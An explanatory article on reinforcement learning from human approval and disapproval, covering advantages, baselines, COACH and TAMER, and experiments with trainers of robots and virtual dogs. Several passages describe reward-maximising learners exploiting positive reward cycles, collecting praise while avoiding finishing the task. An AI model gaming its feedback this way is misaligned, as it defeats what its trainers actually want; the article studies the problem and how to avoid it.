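# Learning policies directly from human approval and disapproval in reinforcement learning

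## What does it mean to learn from approval and disapproval?

A machine learns from approval and disapproval when a person watches it act and signals "good" or "bad", and it changes its behaviour in response. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the signal, such as the scoring rule in a game, but here a person provides the signal by pressing buttons.

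MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used human approval and disapproval to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds the robot moved forward, moved backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. In one exercise the robot had to drive towards a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near. The button presses were the only information the robot received about the task.

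Learning from approval and disapproval is attractive because the trainer does not need to know how to program, or even how to do the task well. The trainer only has to judge behaviour accurately, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Roboticists still use such simple signals. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that work alongside people in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and seven of those studies collected binary or scalar ratings.

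Each button press gives the robot little information. "Bad" does not indicate which of its other four actions would have been better, or by how much. At thirty decisions a second, most decisions get no press. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the simplest version of the approval signal, which is +1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for silence. The problem is to improve the robot's behaviour using such sparse feedback.

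### States, actions and advantages

A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available in that state. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the learner tries to maximize the total of future rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that comes two steps after the next reward adds 0.81 to the total. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

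Three quantities follow from these. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted total to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total to expect when the policy picks the first action too, so it is the average of the action values, each weighted by its probability. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

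A positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy would achieve on average from the same state.

Suppose there is one state with three actions, worth 0, 1 and 2, and the episode ends after one action. A beginner picks the worst action 90% of the time and the other two 5% of the time each, so its state value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15. An expert picks the best action 90% of the time and the other two 5% of the time each, so its state value is 1.85.

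| Action | Action value | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.15 | −1.85 |
| Middle | 1 | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| Best | 2 | +1.85 | +0.15 |

The middle action is worth 1 in both cases, but its advantage changes sign because advantage compares an action with the learner's current behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues made the same argument in general terms, using a learner that goes from almost always choosing the worst of three actions to almost always choosing the best. A trainer whose presses tracked advantage would praise the middle action early in training and disapprove of it later.

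Advantages also average to zero when each action is weighted by its probability under the policy that defines them, so a trainer who reported exact advantages could not approve of every action. For the beginner, the average is 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 1.85 = 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this property in one of its proofs.

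These definitions presuppose a reward, but nobody has written one down for the robot. The learner that Arumugam and colleagues describe has no access to the true reward, even if one exists. The values are then defined by a standard that the trainer has in mind, and the learner's only evidence of that standard is the trainer's presses.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

A policy has parameters, written $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and changing them changes the probabilities. The policy gradient is the direction of change in which the expected total reward $J(\theta)$ rises fastest. It looks hard to compute, because a new policy also leads the learner into different states. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999 that the gradient can take a form in which this effect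 on the states does not appear:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\right].$$

The average runs over the states and actions that the policy produces. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the action value sets how far to move in that direction. A learner can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and observing the outcome, and adjust its parameters each time. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) shows that the missing constant of proportionality is the average length of an episode, which the step size absorbs.

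In the three-action example, suppose each action has an adjustable score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The middle action has probability 0.05 for both the beginner and the expert. Taking it changes its score by its value times 0.95, and taking either of the other actions changes the middle action's score by that other action's value times −0.05. The average change is 0.05 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 × (−0.05) = +0.0425 for the beginner and −0.0425 for the expert. In both cases the sign matches that of the middle action's advantage.

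It is possible to subtract from the action value any quantity $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action, and the expected update stays the same. Such a quantity is a baseline. The proof needs only the fact that probability times the gradient of log-probability equals the gradient of the probability:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

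The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no slope, and the baseline's contribution cancels.

A baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Adding 100 to all three values in the example leaves the beginner's average movement for the middle score at 0.0425, but the individual movements go from 0, 0.95 and −0.1 to −5, 95.95 and −5.1. A learner would need an enormous number of trials to find the small average among them. Subtracting the state value from the original values reduces the noise, cutting the variance of the beginner's movements from about 0.044 to 0.031. Lehmann shows that, under a simplifying approximation, the state value is the baseline that minimises the variance. With that baseline, the weight on each update is the advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as judging an outcome by how it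 compared with what was expected from that state, rather than by how good it was.

Subtracting the state value can also give a single update the right sign. This benefit matters more when the signal comes from a person, because a press of "bad" supplies a sign. When the expert takes the middle action, that action's score ought to fall, but the update without a baseline raises it by 0.95. Only the many trials in which the expert takes the best action correct this error. With the state value subtracted, the same single trial lowers the score by about 0.81.

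The identity also shows which of a trainer's quirks are harmless. If a trainer adds half a point to every judgement in a given state, learning becomes noisier but its average direction stays the same. Adding half a point only for actions that look impressive does change the average direction, because the addition then depends on the action.

The cancellation also requires that the learner average over its own current policy, or correct exactly for any difference. When the data come from another policy, the standard correction multiplies each update by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. These ratios can be huge, so engineers often cap them. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that with capped ratios a constant added to every reward no longer cancels.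 When the expert learns from the beginner's trials, for example, the ratio for the best action is 18. If that ratio is capped at 2, adding a constant $c$ to all three values shifts the expected movement of the middle score by $0.04c$, whereas the exact correction would give no shift. Han and Hu write about language models, for which the state is the prompt together with the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), but the same arithmetic applies to a robot that reuses old presses.

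### Four readings of a press

This leaves open what number a press stands for. Zhang and colleagues count interpretation among the main challenges of the field because it determines how the feedback changes the policy. Four interpretations recur in the literature, and they differ on a simple case in which the trainer presses "good" when a beginner takes the middle action and "bad" when the same learner, now an expert, takes it again.

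Read most literally, a button press is a reward. The learner then looks for behaviour that collects as much approval as possible over time, and an action can be worth taking merely because it leads to situations where more approval follows. Existing algorithms can be used unaltered on this reading, and MacGlashan and colleagues mention a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room as cases where this approach had some success. The change from "good" to "bad" looks like a change in how rewards are assigned.

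Alternatively, a press can be treated as a sample of the trainer's own function, which scores every action in every state. The learner fits a prediction of that function and takes the action with the highest predicted score, as in TAMER, a method from 2009. It does not add up future presses, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. For that reason, *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) treats the procedure as equivalent to learning the action values of the best possible policy. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) shows that it is also equivalent to the reward reading with a discount factor of zero, so the two readings differ less than their names suggest. If the middle action received equal numbers of early "goods" and late "bads", the prediction would average out near zero, which would not match the feedback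 from either stage of training.

A press might instead be evidence about which action is right, from a trainer who labels an action correctly with some probability $C$. Zhang and colleagues give the rule from a method called Advise: if an action has $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, its weight is $C^{\Delta}/(C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta})$. If the trainer is right 80% of the time, one net "right" label gives a weight of 0.8 and three give 0.98. On this view, the early "good" for the middle action was an error, because a better action was already available.

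The remaining reading is that a press estimates the action's advantage under the current policy. Both presses are then correct, and their signs match the +0.85 and −0.85 in the table. The learner can substitute the press for the advantage in the policy gradient, which is the idea behind COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method of MacGlashan and colleagues. But an exact advantage depends on the learner's probabilities, and MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know them. The trainer can only estimate the policy by watching the learner act.

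These readings are claims about what people do when they press buttons, so we cannot choose among them by mathematics. The answer may also differ from person to person. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the nature of the feedback varied with the trainer and with the instructions the trainer had received.

### Direct methods and reward models

Methods also differ in whether the learner needs a model of the person. Some use a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements and stands in for the person during training. Arumugam and colleagues contrast their own work with the best-known early example using deep networks, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. In that work, people compared pairs of short clips of behaviour, a model learned to turn their preferences into scores, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximised the scores. Hundreds or thousands of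 human judgements were enough to fit the model, but the algorithm still needed millions of training steps on some tasks.

A direct method skips the model and uses the judgements themselves to change the policy. COACH does this, as does KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a 2024 method that trains language models on outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. The advantage reading is a counterexample, at least in spirit, to Coroiu and colleagues' claim that feedback in any format must eventually become a reward score for the algorithm to use. The press enters the update as a number, but that number is already a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour, and no later step adds it up as reward.

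A method is direct if it learns without a reward model, whether or not it treats the trainer's button presses as advantages. Learners that accumulate raw presses as rewards or count "right" and "wrong" labels are therefore direct too. TAMER does have a reward model in the sense used here, since it learns to predict the trainer's judgements and acts on the predictions. When the trainer stops giving feedback, a direct method has no new judgements to learn from, although it may reuse old ones, while a reward model can keep scoring new behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything the trainer judged.

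## What do people mean when they approve, and why is it not an ordinary reward?

Reading a press as a reward to collect can go badly wrong, even when every press is sensible. Suppose a trainer wants a learner to cross a grid and reach a goal nine steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each correct step, +5 for arriving and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns eight rewards of 1 and then the 5, worth about 12.3 in total. Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth

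$$1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 50.3.$$

A learner that maximises reward will therefore avoid finishing, even when it is right next to the goal. Reaching the goal from there gives a reward of 5, while stepping back to start the loop is worth 0.99 × 50.3, or about 49.7.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation on an eight-by-five grid. They trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from accumulated reward, on the feedback just described, plus −1 for entering forbidden cells. It performed badly because it learned to avoid ending the trial.

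Such a loop is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. A trainer can break this one by giving about 50 for reaching the goal, or by subtracting 1 for every step back. Rewarding only arrival also works, but then the learner has to find the goal without help. A more short-sighted learner would also avoid the loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only 4.7 to a learner next to the goal, so it goes to the goal for the reward of 5. But a trainer who relies on these remedies has to design incentives and foresee every loop that the feedback might create. Several groups of researchers have studied whether people teach this way.

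### Early evidence from a chat room and a kitchen

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a single program trained by a whole community. Cobot ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users talked and typed verbs to act out gestures. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted ordinary gestures such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. In five months, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about a dozen each, but a handful of devoted users did much more of the training than the rest.

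Cobot estimated each user's preferences separately, and it learned to match them for users whose preferences were clear. But average reward over time, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, worked poorly for Cobot because users' tastes drifted as they got used to it or bored with it, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. If feedback is treated as reward, Cobot stops receiving reward from these users even though it is behaving as they want.

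Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied individual teachers in Sophie's Kitchen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project in which people trained a software agent with rewards and punishments. The agent used Q-learning, and Thomaz (2006) reports that people violated the algorithm's assumptions by giving rewards in anticipation, to guide what the agent would do next. Reinforcement learning can handle a late reward but not an early one. If a teacher presses "good" as the agent turns towards the right object, the algorithm credits the reward to whatever the agent has just done.

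People also gave more positive than negative feedback. Thomaz suggests this may reflect their opinions about motivation, or a feeling that the robot ignored punishment. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) found the same tendency towards praise among students training a program to play Tetris.

A small bias of this kind can mislead a learner that adds up rewards. Suppose a trainer's judgements are otherwise perfect but each one is 0.1 too generous. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 on every step forever adds up to 10, twice the reward for reaching the goal in the grid. The same constant doesn't change a policy gradient on average, because it acts only as a baseline.

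The lean toward praise is also hard to reconcile with the idea that presses are exact advantages, since those average to zero under the learner's current policy. But it does not rule the idea out, because a trainer whose picture of an improving learner is slightly out of date would see most actions as better than usual and praise more than punish. There is some evidence that trainers keep such a picture. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, people changed how they gave rewards as they refined their mental model of the agent.

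### Incentives or messages?

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed praise and punishment work through the same learning mechanisms as any other good or bad outcome. Teachers who shared that assumption would take care not to create positive reward cycles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to test whether people do this. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller account with further experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

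The task uses a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the lower left and should reach a house at the upper right by walking up the left side and along the top. It should stay out of the other four tiles, which are a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. They answered with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1).

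The revealing sequence is up, up, right, down, down, left, which takes the dog most of the way along the path, then through the garden and back to the start. A teacher who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one gives a total of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 for the round trip, because leaving the garden counts as correct. People gave an average total of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total. Their average response over all 24 moves was −0.03, so general generosity doesn't explain the positive totals.

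Ho and colleagues checked whether people believed a dog would put up with a scolding for the sake of later praise. Of the 39 people asked, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The slider may also have mixed two kinds of feedback, with treats and shocks as incentives and "Good dog!" as a message. A second study separated them by giving 40 people a slider with only physical consequences, such as shocks and biscuits, and another 40 one with only praise and scolding. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

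The first experiment also counts against the strictest version of the advantage reading. If a move earns a true reward $r$ and takes the learner from state $s$ to state $s'$, its advantage without discounting is $r+V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$. Around a closed loop every state value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{\text{loop}}A^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{\text{loop}} r.$$

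A round trip through the garden achieves nothing that the owner wants, so exact advantages could not add up to a positive number, assuming people pictured the same sort of untrained dog each time. The mismatch probably arose partly because people used the slider coarsely, with 79% of responses almost exactly on one of its five marked points. A rough label can have the right sign but the wrong size, in which case the labels for a round trip no longer cancel out.

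People might still change how they give feedback once they saw a learner exploiting their praise. Ho and colleagues tested this in three experiments of 180 people each, using a learner that actually responded to feedback. Two of the experiments presented it as a dog and one as a four-year-old boy. Each participant trained one of six algorithms over ten short "days". Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. Tests with simulated teachers had already shown that all six could learn the task from well-chosen incentives.

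People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the evidence-based learners to finish the task. The reward maximisers tended to collect praise on the path and never enter the house. People did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less, and in the first of these experiments they gave slightly more of this praise to the learners that planned ahead. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train.

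This is strong evidence that people do not design their feedback as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence about what they do instead. Teachers may have kept praising because they thought of praise as a message, or because they could not work out why the dog was misbehaving. They also differed in what they praised. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Sarin, Ho and colleagues provide some independent support for the communication view in *Punishment*. They found that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

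Even if approval is a message, "good" could mean "that was the right action" or "that was better than what you usually do". The evidence-based learners in these experiments assume the first meaning. Under that assumption, approval of an action should not depend on how the learner has been behaving.

### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The experimenters told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted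 route.

Each person watched three episodes and responded to every step with a slider, which the experimenters coded from −50 to 50 with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so the feedback did not affect it. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. In the last episode, every dog took the same detour, which was an improvement for the first group, no change for the second and a decline for the third. The comparison uses only each person's response to the first step of that last episode.

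| Condition | First two episodes | Last episode | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) | Positive |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) | Near zero |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) | Negative |

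The tests against zero are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests for whether responses tend to fall on one side of zero. A Kruskal-Wallis test comparing all three groups at once found a difference (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of tests, the improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ reliably from each other.

So people judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. That contradicts any method that assumes feedback depends only on the state and the action. The difference between groups is better established than the claim that the improving group's feedback was positive, which depends on a one-sided test. With Z = 1.71, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. They also changed the description of the dog together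 with its behaviour in the first two episodes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The exact advantage interpretation fits the results less well. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again is neither better nor worse than usual, so the advantage is zero, yet the steady group's feedback was clearly negative. The degrading group should have given the lowest feedback, because its dog had been taking a better route, but its average was higher than the steady group's. That difference may be due to chance, but the steady group's negative feedback is harder to explain that way.

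One plausible explanation is that people compared the dog with what they thought it should have learned by then. A trainer who had already given negative feedback for the detour in two episodes might expect a responsive dog to stop taking it, and scold the dog for making no progress when it didn't. If so, feedback is still a comparison, but with the trainer's expectation rather than the learner's actual policy. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

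A mistaken standard does no harm if the trainer applies it equally to every action in a state, because it is then just another baseline. People still need to rank the available actions correctly at a given stage of training, and by roughly the right amounts. The virtual-dog experiment did not test whether they do, because it compared one step across three histories and never two steps after the same history. It is much stronger evidence that feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with how the learner has been behaving, than that feedback equals the exact advantage.

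### Habits that advantage would explain

MacGlashan and colleagues draw a second argument for the advantage reading from animal training. Behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teach trainers several habits that fit advantages but not a fixed score for each action. The earlier example of a beginner and an expert choosing among actions worth 0, 1 and 2 shows how each habit arises.

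Under diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. In the example, the best action's advantage shrinks from 1.85 for the beginner to 0.15 for the expert, and it would reach zero for a learner that always took that action. Tapering off praise saves the trainer effort and removes the need to announce when training ends and work begins.

Differential feedback varies in strength with how much an action improves or worsens behaviour. For the beginner, the best action has more than twice the advantage of the middle one, so the beginner gets stronger feedback for the action it most needs to learn. The TurtleBot's trainer, one of the paper's authors, deliberately used both habits to focus on behaviour that still needed work.

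A trainer who rewards improvement praises a mediocre action while it is better than what the learner usually does, and disapproves of it once the learner usually does better, as with the middle action in the example. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping. It always gives the learner a way to improve, even when the best action is too rare for the trainer to see and praise.

Experts recommend these habits, but untrained people may not follow them. The virtual-dog experiment is evidence that people do reward improvement. The evidence for diminishing returns is that praise often tapers off during training, but that could also be because trainers get tired.

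### Does praise taper because the learner improves or because the trainer tires?

The most detailed measurements of tapering come from two of the garden experiments, in which people trained a single dog over several "days". Ho and colleagues programmed the dog to improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of the feedback it got. In the first experiment, 37 people saw two days of perfect behaviour before the dog walked the loop through the garden. The total for the loop was +0.67, lower than the +1.20 for isolated moves, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. In the second experiment, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop. The total for the loop was then +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Praise for the correct intermediate steps had also declined steadily, but was still about 0.43 on a scale that ended at 1.

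Praise declined, as expected if it reflects advantage, but it leveled off too soon. When a dog has done the right thing seven days in a row, doing it again has no advantage over its usual behavior, yet people still praised it at nearly the level marked "Good dog!".

The same people were good at judging how well the dog was doing, as they would need to be if their feedback compared its behaviour with what it usually did. In the first experiment, their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true schedule. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were less accurate. The 2019 article gives a correlation of 0.44 for these, although in 2015 Ho and colleagues reported 0.85 for the same experiment. If the lower figure is right, people judge a learner's ability much more accurately than how fast it is changing.

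Fatigue could produce the same decline. The slider started each time at "doing nothing", so a bored participant who moved it less would have seemed to give weaker praise. The sessions were short, with at most 58 responses before the end of the loop day in the longer experiment, so exhaustion is less likely but can't be ruled out. Boredom was certainly a factor over the five months of Cobot's training, and Isbell and colleagues list it alongside the silence of satisfied users.

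Knox and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations, although they did not set out to measure fatigue. In their first experiment, 27 people knew that they were teaching the Tetris program and 30 believed that they were commenting on a recording. The researchers thought it most likely that teachers would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well. The two groups gave feedback equally often, and in a Bayesian analysis, no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference. How often people respond therefore does not seem to depend on whether they believe their responses have an effect.

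The second experiment tested whether deliberately bad play would make trainers give more feedback. For 30 people, the program chose worse placements for its pieces whenever their feedback became less frequent. For another 30, it played badly at times set by drops in some other trainer's feedback, and for the remaining 19 it always chose the placement it predicted they would like best. Bad play should increase feedback if trainers had been giving less because they were satisfied, but not if they were only tired.

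Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had trained the program to clear more than ten lines a game, since deliberate mistakes stand out only when the program otherwise plays well. Among these, the 10 people whose program reacted to their silence gave more feedback than the 16 whose program always played as well as it could, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This is weak evidence that trainers respond to how the learner is doing, because it comes from a small group chosen for its success. The extra feedback did not make the program play better.

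The virtual-dog experiment gives a better reason to think that fatigue is not the only influence on feedback. Fatigue makes feedback rarer or weaker, but it does not turn praise into scolding. All the participants judged the crucial step at the start of the third episode, yet they disagreed about whether it was good or bad. People's feedback therefore depends on the learner's past behaviour. It remains unknown how much of the tapering in a long training session comes from this dependence and how much comes from boredom.

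The reason a trainer stops giving feedback matters less to some learners than to others. COACH, which uses a press in place of the advantage, leaves the policy unchanged when there is no press, so a tired trainer slows learning but doesn't reverse it. If a learner instead adds up presses as rewards, the behaviour that used to earn praise loses its value when the praise stops, whatever the reason.

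## How does one approval change the policy?

COACH is an actor-critic method with a person in place of the critic. An ordinary actor-critic learner has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a learned estimate of the value of each state. After every action, the learner uses the critic to work out how much better or worse things went than expected. This number is the temporal-difference error,

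$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the critic's value for the current state is 4, and an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5.

The error $\delta$ estimates the advantage. If the critic's values are right, the average of $r+\gamma V(s')$ over the rewards and next states that might follow the action is the action value, so the average of $\delta$ is the advantage, $Q^\pi-V^\pi$. The learner then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step.

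A critic needs rewards to learn from, and the robot has none. But the actor uses only the number $\delta$, not the critic's values. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a trainer's feedback $f$ already estimates the advantage, it can replace $\delta$:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

They write the last factor as $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, which is equivalent. Dividing by the probability makes up for how seldom the learner tries an unlikely action. An action with probability 0.05 comes up one-eighteenth as often as one with probability 0.9, so each trial of it has to count for more.

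If $f$ averages to the action value minus a baseline, this update follows the policy gradient on average and so moves towards a local optimum. A button press is a much cruder signal than that difference. When $f$ can only be +1, −1 or 0, Arumugam and colleagues treat it as a guide to the direction of the update, and the learning rate and the gradient determine the update's size.

### One press worked by hand

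In this example, a learner has one state and three actions. Its policy uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, as in the earlier three-action example. All three scores start at 0, so the actions are equally likely, and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner takes the third action and the trainer presses "good".

For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability has one entry per score. The entry for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for any other action is minus that action's probability. Here the entries are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3. Multiplying by 0.5 and by $f=+1$ gives new scores of −0.167, −0.167 and +0.333. Their exponentials are 0.846, 0.846 and 1.396, which sum to 3.089, so the third action's new probability is 1.396/3.089, or about 0.45.

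| Trainer's response | Change in third score | Change in each other score | New probability of third action | New probability of each other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.333 | −0.167 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Bad | −0.333 | +0.167 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After "bad", the other two actions share the lost probability equally, because the press contains no information about which of them is better.

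Approvals have less effect as an action becomes more probable. A second "good" for the third action raises its probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and another raises it to 0.63. Giving the opposite feedback does not quite undo a mistaken press. If the trainer approves the third action once and then disapproves of it once, its probability ends at 0.35 instead of returning to 0.33, because the second update starts from different probabilities.

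Disapproval of a strong habit has little effect too. If one action has probability 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, one "bad" lowers the first action's probability only to 0.893, and it takes 15 in a row to bring it below one half. From 0.99 it takes about 140. This may partly explain why Arumugam and colleagues sometimes found COACH "locked" into repeating one action whatever feedback they gave, although they suspected the cause was the way their version mapped complex images to a few actions. Their own method, Deep COACH, adds a term to the update that pulls the probabilities towards equality, so a few presses are enough to change which action is most likely.

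On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes the chosen action's score directly, without the factor that shrinks for likely actions. In the three-action example, each "bad" would then lower the habit's score by a full 0.5, and ten would bring its probability from 0.99 to below one half. With exact advantages, the variant makes the same average update as the original rule. But trainers tend to lean towards praise, and a constant added to every judgement no longer cancels. The extra praise raises each action's score in proportion to how often the learner takes that action, which strengthens whatever the learner already does.

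A robot never sees the same camera image twice, so an approval has to affect similar situations too. The TurtleBot's scores were weighted sums of image features, such as how much pink appeared in one part of the picture, and a press changed the weights. Suppose a policy has a single feature, which equals 1 in the frame where the trainer approves the third action. In another frame, where the feature equals 0.5, the approval raises that action's probability from 0.33 to 0.39. The approval therefore also changes what the robot does in situations the trainer has not judged, and its behavior there may get better or worse.

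### From a single press to live training

The simple update assumes that each press arrives together with the action it concerns. MacGlashan and colleagues built Real-time COACH for learners that act faster than people can respond. Before training, the programmer chooses a learning rate $\alpha$, a delay of $d$ steps and one or more decay rates $\lambda$. For each decay rate, the learner keeps an eligibility trace $e_\lambda$, which is a fading record of recent actions and starts at zero. The learner then repeats four operations:

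1. It chooses an action according to its current policy and carries it out.
2. It observes the next state, adds up the presses that arrived during the step to get $f$, and notes which trace the trainer has selected.
3. It updates every trace with the action from $d$ steps ago: $e_\lambda\leftarrow\lambda e_\lambda+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d})$.
4. It changes the policy using only the selected trace: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e_\lambda$.

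Adding up presses lets a trainer show how strongly they approve or disapprove, since three quick presses of "good" count as +3. The TurtleBot's steps last only 33 milliseconds, so a person can hardly press twice within one, and rapid presses produce several updates instead. In the game used in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), a person types instructions to a software partner and presses "good" or "bad" while it carries them out. Suhr and Artzi keep only the sign of the sum, so three presses count the same as one, and a "good" and a "bad" in the same interval cancel out. This keeps a trainer from distorting the policy by pressing repeatedly, but it also removes a way to express emphasis.

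### Matching a press to an action

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, which is 6 to 24 actions later for the TurtleBot. MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, at the fast end of that range. A short delay makes sense with a trace, because the trace spreads credit from the matched action back to older ones but never forward to newer ones. A longer delay would give no credit to the right action whenever the trainer reacted quickly.

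The lower limit of 0.2 seconds comes from *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which introduced TAMER. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds faster than that, based on a study of response times in visual search. They give each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it, rather than choosing a single delay. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each of the TurtleBot's actions in that window gets about 5.5% of the credit.

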